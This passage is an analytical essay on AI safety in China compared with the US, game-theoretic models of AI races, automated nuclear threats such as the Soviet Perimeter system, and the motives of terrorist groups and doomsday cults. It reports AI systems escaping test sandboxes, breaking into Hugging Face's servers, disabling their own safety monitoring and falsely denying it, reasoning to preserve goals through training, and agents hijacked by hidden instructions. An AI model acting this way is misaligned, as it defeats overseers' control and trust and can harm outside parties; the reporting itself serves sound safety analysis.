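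The early efforts were mostly voluntary. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covered safety commitments by Chinese companies and the launch of the China AI Safety & Development Association, which its founders presented as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. In July 2025 Concordia AI and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks, including loss of control and biological and cyber threats, with "red lines" that models should not cross. That September DeepSeek's researchers published a safety evaluation of their R1 model with a paper in *Nature*. They rated R1 alone as moderately safe, about as safe as an older version of GPT-4o, and safer when a separate filter checked its conversations.

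Several leading companies took further safety measures in autumn 2026. Thorbecke reports that Tencent published an 81-page document on its Hy4 model, including outside evaluations of frontier risks, and was the first major Chinese AI company to do so. DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Alibaba added new guardrails to its latest flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed. Zhipu (Z.ai) reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in stages.

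Releasing a model in stages or keeping it closed is better evidence of concern than publishing a document, because Chinese companies have attracted many users by giving their models away and could lose some by restricting access. But either step could also have a commercial motive. Alibaba may simply want to charge for its best model. The changes are only a few months old and came after several widely reported incidents in the United States, so it is too early to know whether they will last.

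Some of the same companies are working towards the kind of AI that the frameworks warn about. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has said that self-improving AI will require international cooperation to keep it safe. These positions are compatible, but a company that builds such AI before that cooperation exists is taking a risk on everyone's behalf, and American labs do much the same.

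Competition may also weaken caution. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, who wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks that American developers were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel those risks themselves, while acknowledging a need for balance. Speeding up is a poor way to discover a danger that might be irreversible, but Xu's remarks suggest that some neglect comes from being behind rather than from indifference. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-authored a paper that described the behaviour of agents as potentially "untrustworthy".

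### Outside tests of Chinese models

Foreign governments can test Chinese open-weight models without the developers' cooperation. This partly makes up for China's secrecy, because a foreign laboratory can find flaws that the developers would rather not discuss, much as Sweden detected Chernobyl's fallout before the Soviet Union acknowledged the accident. But outsiders can test only the models that companies release, and usually only after their release.

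In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. When testers used a common "jailbreak", a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals, the most secure of the three, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The testers also tried to hijack agents by hiding malicious instructions in material the agents had to read. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow those instructions.

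These two weaknesses have different implications. Refusing malicious requests mainly protects the public, so a developer who cared only about its customers might neglect it. DeepSeek V3.2 later complied with most of Hall's direct authoritarian requests, which fits that pattern, although there is no evidence that Beijing asked for this. Resistance to hijacking, however, helps operators keep control of their agents. An agent that follows a stranger's hidden instructions may send its own operator's passwords to a thief, which is in neither DeepSeek's interest nor the Chinese government's. The weakness to hijacking therefore looks more like haste or a lack of resources than a choice to leave other people unprotected.

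CAISI is an agency of a rival government, and American officials used its results to argue for buying American AI, which is a reason for caution about the framing. The tests covered models from 2025.

CAISI and UK AISI next assessed Kimi K3, a model released in July 2026 by Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer. Their findings are in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One benchmark gave each model a known vulnerability and measured whether it could develop a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, put Kimi K3's overall score at 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Because the test measured ability rather than safety, the low score meant that Kimi K3 could do less damage at the time, but it did not show that Moonshot had been careful.

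In August the American security company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese startup Moonshot, had escaped a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing software. UK AISI had developed the sandbox, but the finding was Frontier Security's, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026). The model did not attack any outside organisation. Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, blamed a lack of guardrails in the public model and said this made it "a very good hacking model", according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). His company sells security services, and Moonshot did not immediately comment.

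Kimi K3's escape from a sandbox is evidence about both the model's behaviour and the quality of the sandbox. It does show that the model would cross a boundary its testers had set, which a control safeguard should prevent.

Thorbecke notes that Moonshot then reduced the cyber capabilities of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It released the model in October and published the weights in November. Even so, when UK AISI tested the model on three new simulated computer networks, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an American model that represented the frontier of closed models in June. Neither model completed the hardest network. Because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights are public, a violent group could use it without its safeguards.

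The AI safety lab Apollo Research studied Zhipu's model in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026). In rare cases, without prompting, GLM-5.3 reasoned about how its actions during training would affect later versions of itself. It seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, but Apollo Research warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. That would be a serious problem for a ruler, because retraining is the obvious way to correct an AI that has started to disobey. The researchers do not tie the behavior to anything particular to China.

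Chinese researchers also publish unwelcome results. Thorbecke describes a study in which a Shanghai safety lab linked to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found that the building blocks of a loss of control were already appearing. In August 2026 Concordia AI reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that its risk indices for frontier AI had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold. Soviet scientists could not have published anything comparable about reactors or anthrax in the early 1980s. The party may allow such work because it finds the results useful, and could stop allowing it.

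### The comparison with American developers

Several failings that look like evidence about dictatorship also occur in the United States. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws. It had loosened their safety restrictions but gave them no direct access to the internet. The models broke out, inferred that Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan 钟言, 2026), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website about who should take the blame if AI escapes control, compared the models to a student who climbs out of the exam hall to search the teacher's desk for the answers.

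This was worse than the Kimi K3 incident, because the models attacked a real company. Anthropic and Meta also reported escapes from test environments that summer. If Frontier Security's finding shows that Chinese developers neglect control, these incidents show that American developers do too.

By mid-October, OpenAI's published list of cases of its agents misbehaving had grown to 19, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two other cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to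 weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them falsely denied it.

Outsiders know about most of these cases because OpenAI disclosed them. Chinese developers have published no comparable list, and an American company reported Kimi K3's escape. Chinese agents may misbehave less often because they are less capable, fewer people may have tested them for misbehaviour, or Chinese companies may see the same behaviour and keep quiet. The Soviet accidents suggest that the companies are keeping quiet, but the available evidence cannot settle the question. Companies in democracies can also delay disclosure, and in the Medicare case one took three months to tell a government about a breach.

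The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers in its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all received grades in the D range, as did the American companies Meta and xAI. The best American companies therefore outscored the worst American ones by about as much as they outscored the Chinese ones.

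Companies also score higher on the index if they publish a lot about their safety policies. The institute acknowledged in an earlier edition that such publishing is less common in China, where companies rely more on government rules. The Chinese grades may therefore understate what the companies do in private. They might also be too high, if the companies don't fully follow their published policies.

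Open weights complicate the comparison further, because a Chinese company that publishes its weights, however responsible it is, cannot watch for misuse and cut off a customer as an American company with a closed model can. TC260 acknowledges the weaknesses of open models' safeguards, but it also criticises closed models because the developer alone decides on the safeguards and outsiders struggle to audit them. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face used Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate OpenAI's intrusion because more tightly restricted American models proved less useful.

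The choice between open and closed models has more to do with business and technology policy than with dictatorship. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years. A company that is behind its competitors has good reason to give its models away, wherever it is based.

The two governments' positions are also closer than their politics would suggest. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold talks on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither agreed to slow anything down. President Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and said that this was China's position too. Chinese regulators have arguably written more about loss of control than the American federal government. The greater pressure for caution in the United States comes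 from employees, researchers and journalists, who can publicly criticise both the companies and the president. Their Chinese counterparts have much less freedom to do that.

### Diplomacy, censorship and self-interest

A sceptic could still doubt that Beijing cares about loss of control, because much of its safety talk has an obvious diplomatic use. Zhong Yan uses the Hugging Face break-in to argue that American policy follows the market and gives too little attention to safety. Qing Yuan criticises unilateral export controls and "small circles" of countries that make rules without the developing world. TC260 published its third framework in English as well as Chinese, and Thorbecke thinks it was clearly written with Western readers in mind. Yet when Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", and state media called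 it a "Cold War playbook".

The security services seem to have priorities other than loss of control. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI that did not mention human extinction. According to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), his main concern was that deepfakes and influence operations could damage social stability, followed by cyber threats to sensitive and personal data.

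"Safety" can also be a euphemism for censorship. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and in official use it can include the security of the party. TC260 lists the output of "illegal information" among the dangers of insecure models, and Chinese law bans a lot of political speech. A stronger safety regime could therefore mean better protection from rogue agents, tighter control of what people can ask a chatbot, or both.

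This reading explains a lot, but not everything. Censorship does not require a warning about models that disable their own shutdown scripts. Nor does diplomacy require a regulator to tell domestic developers how to interrupt an agent, or companies to pay for tests of whether their systems could escape control. A government can also sincerely believe that AI is dangerous while blaming the United States for the danger for diplomatic reasons.

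The party's self-interest may matter more than whether its concern about AI is sincere. Thorbecke argues that even officials who dismiss existential threats in public have little incentive to let autonomous machines get out of control if this threatens the party's hold on power. If so, the party might be serious about preventing loss of control while doing nothing to protect the people an obedient AI could help it persecute.

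The Chinese government wants to keep control of AI, but so far it has done little to ensure that it can. Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must show that the chatbot gives acceptable answers to political questions, but no binding rule appears to require it to show that the model will let people switch it off.

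## How rivalry and threats reward the removal of safeguards

A government that wants to control its AI may still accept weak safeguards if it expects a rival to overtake it. Economists and political scientists have built several mathematical models of this problem, which affects democracies as well as dictatorships. Threats create a separate incentive to remove safeguards, because an enemy may find a threat more believable if nobody can call it off.

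### A race in which caution costs the lead

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

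A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival wins safely. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose there are two teams, the maximum capability is 1, enmity is 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. In equilibrium, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If one team cut its safety to 0.49, its chance of winning would rise by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so it would gain 0.005. But it already had a 50% chance of winning, and disaster would now be one percentage point more likely if it won, so it would also lose 0.005. Neither team therefore has a reason to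 change its safety level, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

If enmity falls to 0.5, winning matters half as much, and both teams choose total safety. The general rule for teams that know nothing about anyone's capability is:

safety = maximum capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams), up to a limit of 1

The results are different if the teams know more. For two teams and a maximum capability of 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

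| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Information raises the risk because a team can use it to judge when it needs to cut corners. A team that knows it is weak tries to compensate by being less careful. At an enmity of 1, a team that knows its own capability is 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, but one with a capability of 0.4 chooses only 0.2. When everyone knows everything, the leader chooses only as much safety as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.3, that is a safety level of 0.3 if enmity is 1, or 0.6 if enmity is 0.5.

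More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, an enmity of 1 and no information, the chance of disaster is 80%. The race is safer if skill matters more than risk-taking. For example, if the maximum capability were 2 instead of 1, two teams with no information would choose total safety even at an enmity of 1.

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model covers a single race, in which the teams cannot make agreements or learn from small accidents. But it shows that a race can be dangerous even if nobody is callous. Every team suffers the full loss from a disaster, whereas a ruler who neglects public safety may escape most of the harm. Rivalry could therefore weaken control safeguards even under a ruler who badly wants an AI that obeys him.

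### What an ideological regime would change

Ideology most obviously affects enmity. A regime that divides the world into good and evil camps might consider a rival's success almost as bad as the end of the world. But a democracy might feel much the same about a totalitarian state, so high enmity isn't limited to dictatorships.

Armstrong and colleagues leave out the case of an enmity above 1, in which a regime would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory. Hitler came close to this preference in March 1945, when he ordered the destruction of Germany's own factories and bridges as the Allied armies advanced. Few rulers go that far, and usually only after they have already lost.

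Ideology can also change what a regime believes about the race. If its officials wrongly thought it was behind, it would cut safety further than it needed to. But ideology cannot change how much speed engineers gain by skipping a precaution, which depends on the technology. Nor can it change the number of foreign competitors, unless the regime conquers or sabotages them.

Patience also affects whether rivals race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can race ahead or pause while safety research catches up. Pausing is easier to sustain if safety research is faster, the danger is greater, or the firms care more about the future. A dictator who expects to rule for twenty years might therefore be more willing to pause than a president who faces an election in two, while a dictator who expects a coup next month would be less willing.

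The firms' choice also depends on how dangerous the technology is. In a model of this kind from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out. A ruler whose engineers are afraid to give him bad news might therefore race because he thinks the risk is low, when an accurate report would have persuaded him to pause.

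Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make pausing harder to sustain, which seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing less about capabilities is safer. The results probably differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once and cannot cooperate, so they can use information only to compete. Rivals who meet repeatedly can also use it to check that the other side has paused. A closed dictatorship is harder to check, so its secrecy could make its rivals less willing to slow down.

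### How one reckless competitor affects the rest

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a careful leader can protect everyone by staying ahead. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, considers what happens if all the competitors use their AI. Each competitor chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Loosening the restrictions makes the technology stronger, but if anyone loosens them past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

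The chance of catastrophe depends only on the most reckless player. A more careful player gains no safety from its extra care and is less likely to win the competition, so it does better by loosening its restrictions to match the most reckless player's. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of restriction, even if they value winning very differently, and the most reckless player's preferences determine what that level can be.

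In Polborn's numerical example, two players each value winning at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe. The formula gives a 7% chance of catastrophe if stronger technology is a moderate advantage, and 42% if a small edge nearly always decides who wins. If one player in the first case instead values winning at half of what it would lose in a catastrophe, the chance rises from 7% to 23%, even though the other player's preferences haven't changed. These figures are for the safest equilibrium, and there is always another in which everyone is as reckless as possible.

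This result is the most worrying one for the argument about totalitarian rulers, because it means a single reckless regime could lower safety standards in countries that care about safety. But it holds only if the catastrophe harms everyone equally. Many AI failures would mostly harm the country that caused them, for example by shutting down its power grid. A government would have a selfish reason to prevent those failures, whatever its rivals did.

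*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models how a country's position in the race affects its behaviour. Two states gradually learn about a risky technology. At each step they can wait, use a weaker version that they understand well, or use the most powerful version they can build. Both consider a disaster worse than losing. In this model, more enmity never reduces the risk.

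A state that is far behind usually gives up, because it would probably lose even if it skipped safeguards. A state that is behind but still capable, and that hates its rival, is more dangerous. It may use a technology it barely understands because this is its only chance of winning. If it caught up, it could get the same performance more safely. A hostile dictatorship slightly behind the leader would fit this description better than a very poor one.

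Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can increase the overall danger, because states become more willing to use it. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states refrained from using their most powerful version if each attempt had more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, but always used it if the chance was below about 17%. Reducing the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely over the whole race, though larger reductions would still make one less likely.

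Competition among companies can have a similar effect. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each spends a larger share on speed. Above a certain number, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would affect the firms whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

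The models differ on how the number of competitors affects risk. In Polborn's earlier paper, two is the worst number, because a small advantage is less likely to beat a large field. In each model, though, competitors can end up taking risks that none would take alone. The Chicago model also suggests a remedy, since a firm that convincingly commits to going more slowly gives its rivals a reason to slow down too.

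Slight evidence from the Second World War suggests that a tyrant may not always be the most reckless competitor. In 1942, American physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Polborn quotes Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, as writing that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. The project went ahead after calculations put the danger below a limit of about three in a million. According to Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, German physicists could not rule out an uncontrolled chain reaction either, and Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of ruling a burning planet.

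Speer wrote his memoirs partly to improve his own reputation, and Germany had other reasons for not building a bomb, including the cost and the time it would take. But if his account is right, even Hitler disliked the risk of destroying what he wanted to rule.

### Threats that nobody can call off

A ruler racing rivals to build powerful AI has a reason to skip safeguards that slow him down. He may also want to remove his own ability to call off an attack, because it makes his threats less believable. For example, he might invade a small country and threaten nuclear war if its allies intervene. The allies may not believe him, because they could destroy his country in return. They have more reason to believe him if a machine will launch the missiles automatically and he cannot stop it.

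The economist Thomas Schelling compared this kind of contest to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window will probably win, but if both drivers do this at the same time, neither can swerve.

An off switch would defeat the purpose of such a machine, because an enemy would expect the ruler to use it. This is one of the few cases in which a self-interested ruler who fully understood the danger might deliberately give up control. He would still want other control safeguards to ensure that the system launched only if the enemy did what he had warned against, because a false alarm could destroy his own country.

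### What the Soviet Perimeter system did

The usual historical example is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as "Dead Hand". It came into service in 1985, according to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*. Popular accounts often misleadingly describe it as a doomsday machine that could start a nuclear war by itself.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* gives the most careful description of Perimeter, though it relies on a few unclassified reports. Perimeter was a backup way of sending launch orders if an American attack destroyed normal communications. Its command rockets would fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the order and the codes that authorised it. Missiles in silos could then launch without action by their local crews.

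Soviet designers planned a more automatic version. Once a leader activated it after the first warning of an attack, it would have launched the command rockets by itself unless it received an order to stop within a set time. By all indications, the Soviet Union never deployed it because of the danger that nobody could stop it.

Without a direct order from the supreme commander, a command centre could launch a retaliatory strike only if it had lost contact with him, sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and he had given permission in advance. Even then, people in the command centre had to give the order. Accounts differ on how many were on duty at Perimeter's own post. Beudot mentions three officers, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a 2009 article in *Wired*, describes one man in a bunker with a launch button.

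Perimeter removed a lot of human control after the first decision but left the decisive step to a person. It is also poor evidence that rulers automate weapons to make threats more believable, because the Soviet government kept it secret from the people it would have needed to frighten. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* recounts that two Soviet insiders told *Wired* it had a different purpose, which one of them described as "to cool down all these hotheads". If Soviet leaders knew that their country could always retaliate, they would not need to rush to launch on an uncertain warning. If so, this automation may have made a mistaken launch less likely.

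### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

No government is known to have openly threatened to let a machine start a nuclear war, so Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested such threats with survey experiments in the United Kingdom. They registered their predictions in advance so that they could not choose a hypothesis to fit the results. Respondents read about a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin first gave NATO a vague warning not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

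In a second version of the story, Putin explicitly threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning. Some respondents read that he would decide himself whether to carry out the threat. Others read that an AI system would launch automatically if it detected NATO missiles or aircraft, and that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on.

The first study involved 800 members of the public. Those who read about the automated system put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They also put the chance of an accidental launch over 13 points higher. About 20% of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9% in the other group.

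Schwartz and Horowitz then repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people and milder wording, which left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

The third study is the most relevant to how governments would react, because its respondents were 117 members of the British Parliament. On average, they put the chance of a nuclear attack at 39.1% if the system was automated and 38.5% if it was not, a negligible difference. Yet the automated threat made them about nine percentage points less likely to support defying Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less certain of their estimates when the system was automated, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

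This evidence suggests that automation can make a threat work better, but the effects are modest and not entirely consistent. Answering a survey is also much easier than abandoning an ally in a real crisis. Respondents were told that the system was switched on, which a real ruler would have to prove. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, point out that he could not safely show his enemies the source code and would be tempted to bluff. A successful bluff would give him the benefits of automation while letting him keep the off switch.

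### Whether autocrats automate because they distrust their subordinates

Some researchers expect dictators to find automation especially attractive. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) suggests that a regime that fears a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people can control them. James Johnson makes the same argument in an article for the Modern War Institute. He thinks democracies would be more reluctant to automate them because they are accountable and have more settled relations with their armed forces.

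If a ruler won't let his generals act without him and fears that a first strike will kill him, a machine is one of his few alternatives. Soviet history provides some support for this. During the Cold War, American presidents authorized some generals and admirals to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. Blair (2014) writes that the Soviets avoided this because it was "anathema in a political culture of top-down, centralized control". They built deep bunkers and the Dead Hand instead.

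But the Soviets also distrusted machines. They rejected the fully automatic version of Perimeter and left the last decision to officers, who could act only if the leader had given permission in advance. They did not entirely trust the leader either. To launch a first strike, he needed the defence minister to join him in ordering staff to create an attack signal by hand.

China is a further reason for doubt. Johnson notes that it has kept warheads separate from missiles and that there is no evidence of it giving commanders advance authority to launch. Its leaders seem to have dealt with distrust by adding locks rather than automating. China and the United States have also informally agreed not to automate decisions to use nuclear weapons, though neither could easily check the other's compliance.

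Horowitz and colleagues think distrust matters less than the fear that an enemy could destroy a country's ability to retaliate. A country with that fear is the most likely to accept risky automation. This could apply to a democracy too, and in 2019 two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed an American version of Dead Hand. Distrust probably affects what a frightened autocrat automates, but there is little evidence that distrust alone would make him automate.

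Nuclear launch is unusual because one mistake could kill the ruler. He might be much more willing to automate censorship or policing, where disloyal subordinates are a more immediate danger to him than a machine's errors.

### The argument that democracies must race

Many people in democracies conclude that they must build powerful AI before an authoritarian state does. *Against racing to AGI* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in a 2024 essay that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI. Some who hold this view fear that an authoritarian winner would lack control safeguards and lose control of its AI, while others fear that its safeguards would work and it would dominate everyone else.

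The argument from carelessness depends on how much safety the democracy gives up to win. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning, and the chance of disaster is 20% if the democracy wins and 40% if the dictatorship does. The overall chance of disaster is then 30%. If the democracy races and raises its chance of winning to 70%, the overall chance falls to 26%, as long as neither side becomes less careful. Racing therefore lowers the overall chance only if haste adds less than four percentage points to the chance of disaster whichever side wins. If it adds ten, the overall chance rises to 36%.

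These numbers are invented, but this is the right comparison to make. The smaller the difference in how careful the two sides are, the less haste a democracy can justify. American and Chinese developers both had AI models escape from test environments in 2026, so it would be hard to show that the difference is very large.

Racing can also cause the carelessness it is meant to prevent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if one country races, its opponents become more likely to race as well. For example, the United States might shorten its safety tests because it expects China to skip them. Chinese officials might then see American companies releasing models faster and shorten their own tests to keep up. Americans would then take China's shorter tests as proof that they had been right about China.

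In Polborn's model, the chance of catastrophe rises from 7% to 23% if either player places a higher value on winning, and that player could be a democracy terrified of losing rather than a reckless dictatorship. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a related "Saviour's Trap", in which a competitor that believes its own AI is safer has an additional reason to finish first, so both sides hurry if each believes this about its own AI.

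*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) warns that officials might knowingly accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

Defenders of racing reply that if one side held back, the other would simply win. Aschenbrenner argued that a safety treaty would be unstable in a close race, because either side could abandon it, race ahead and win. This reasoning treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, disputes that. If both governments would rather stop together than win a very dangerous race, each has a reason to stop once it is confident that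 the other will. The main problem is then creating that confidence, which is difficult but not hopeless.

Events in autumn 2026 gave some evidence to both sides of the debate over whether China would join a coordinated slowdown. In September Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. China dismissed the idea, which supports the view that it would not join. But the proposal came from an American company, and China might respond differently to an offer from the American government, with which it did agree to hold talks.

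The best reply is that a lead gives a developer time to work on safety. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wants to deny advanced chips to autocracies so that democracies can build AI more carefully and still build it first. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this up to a point. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level rises in proportion to its lead, and a large enough lead allows total safety. Stafford and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since a hostile rival that is only slightly behind may take more risks. Unless the lead is large enough to make the rival give up, the leader might gain time for its own safety tests while the rival abandons testing.

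The leader would also have to use its lead to work on safety, which a government that is afraid of losing may never feel able to do. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the end of September that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that thought it was about to be overtaken could still skip an audit to save time.

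## The motives and means of terrorist groups and doomsday cults

Governments race to build powerful AI mainly because they fear one another. Terrorist groups and cults are too poor to enter that race, but they may be able to use the AI it produces. How careful they would be depends on their goals, and some have less reason for caution than any government. A group that hopes to rule a country has a reason to avoid killing everyone in it, but that reason doesn't apply to a cult that hopes to end the world.

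### Groups that need survivors and supporters

The terrorism analyst Brian Jenkins wrote in the 1970s that terrorists wanted a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead. He later decided that some wanted both. But even very violent groups worry about what their supporters think. In a 2005 letter that the US government published, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then the deputy leader of al-Qaeda, urged the head of its Iraqi branch to stop releasing videos of hostages being killed, because ordinary Muslims found them repugnant.

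A group with political or territorial aims has much the same interests as a ruler, so it would drop safeguards that protect the public but keep those that help it control the system. If it used AI to guide its drones, for example, it would remove any refusal to attack a crowded market, but it would still test whether the drones could recognise its own fighters, and it would want to be able to call them back.

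How much such a group would suffer from its own attack also depends on the weapon. A bomb in an enemy's capital kills nobody the group needs, but an epidemic would eventually reach its own supporters. In 2002 al-Qaeda's spokesman, Suleiman Abu Ghaith, claimed the right to kill four million Americans, a monstrous but limited number. Al-Qaeda's work on biological weapons before 2001 concentrated on anthrax, which does not spread from person to person. It may have chosen anthrax for other reasons, but such a group has a selfish reason to avoid anything that could harm everybody, including an AI system that nobody controls.

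Religious groups can have ordinary political aims too. In 1984, followers of the Indian guru Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in an Oregon town with salmonella as part of a plan to keep voters at home and win a county election. The attack made 751 people ill but killed no one.

Even a group that expects the end of the world may behave practically. The Islamic State named its magazine after Dabiq, a Syrian town where, according to a prophecy, Muslims would fight a final battle against their enemies. When it was about to lose the town in 2016, it played down the coming battle's importance and started a magazine with a different name. It also ran courts and collected taxes in Mosul for three years, which suggests it wanted to govern people rather than kill everyone.

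### People who would destroy the world

A few people might want mass death. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls them the "apocalyptic residual", meaning actors who would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them greatly. He counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15% of the world's population dies, or if global economic output falls by more than half for over a decade.

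Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, to show why even a few people willing to cause mass destruction could matter. Most people would never make one, but some would, out of ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or a wish to extort money, or just to see what happened. No single bomber could end civilisation, but hundreds of them, each destroying a city, might. If one attack could kill billions, the weapon could threaten civilisation even if it were fairly difficult to make. He thinks that if five semi-skilled people could make such a weapon in a year, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years without much stronger policing.

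Émile Torres, another philosopher, looked for real people who fit this description in *Who Would Destroy the World?* (2018). Torres asks who would press a button that killed everyone, and finds candidates among apocalyptic believers, radical environmentalists who see humanity as a disease, people who think that ending life is the only way to end suffering, and people with a private hatred of the world. Eric Harris, one of the two teenagers who murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999, had written in his journal that nobody should survive. Pistono and Yampolskiy also list doomsday cults among the possible makers of malevolent AI. Torres's examples are better evidence because these people said what they wanted, and some of them then killed.

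Nobody knows how many such people there are, but simple arithmetic shows what the number would mean. Suppose that one person in ten million would destroy civilisation if able to, and that ability has nothing to do with motive:

| People able to do it | Expected number who would | Chance that at least one would |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 10% |
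| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 10 | Over 99.9% |

The rate of one in ten million is invented. If the true rate were ten times lower, the danger in each row would equal the danger now shown for a tenth as many people. So the rarity of these people is reassuring only while few people have the means, and AI could give the means to many more.

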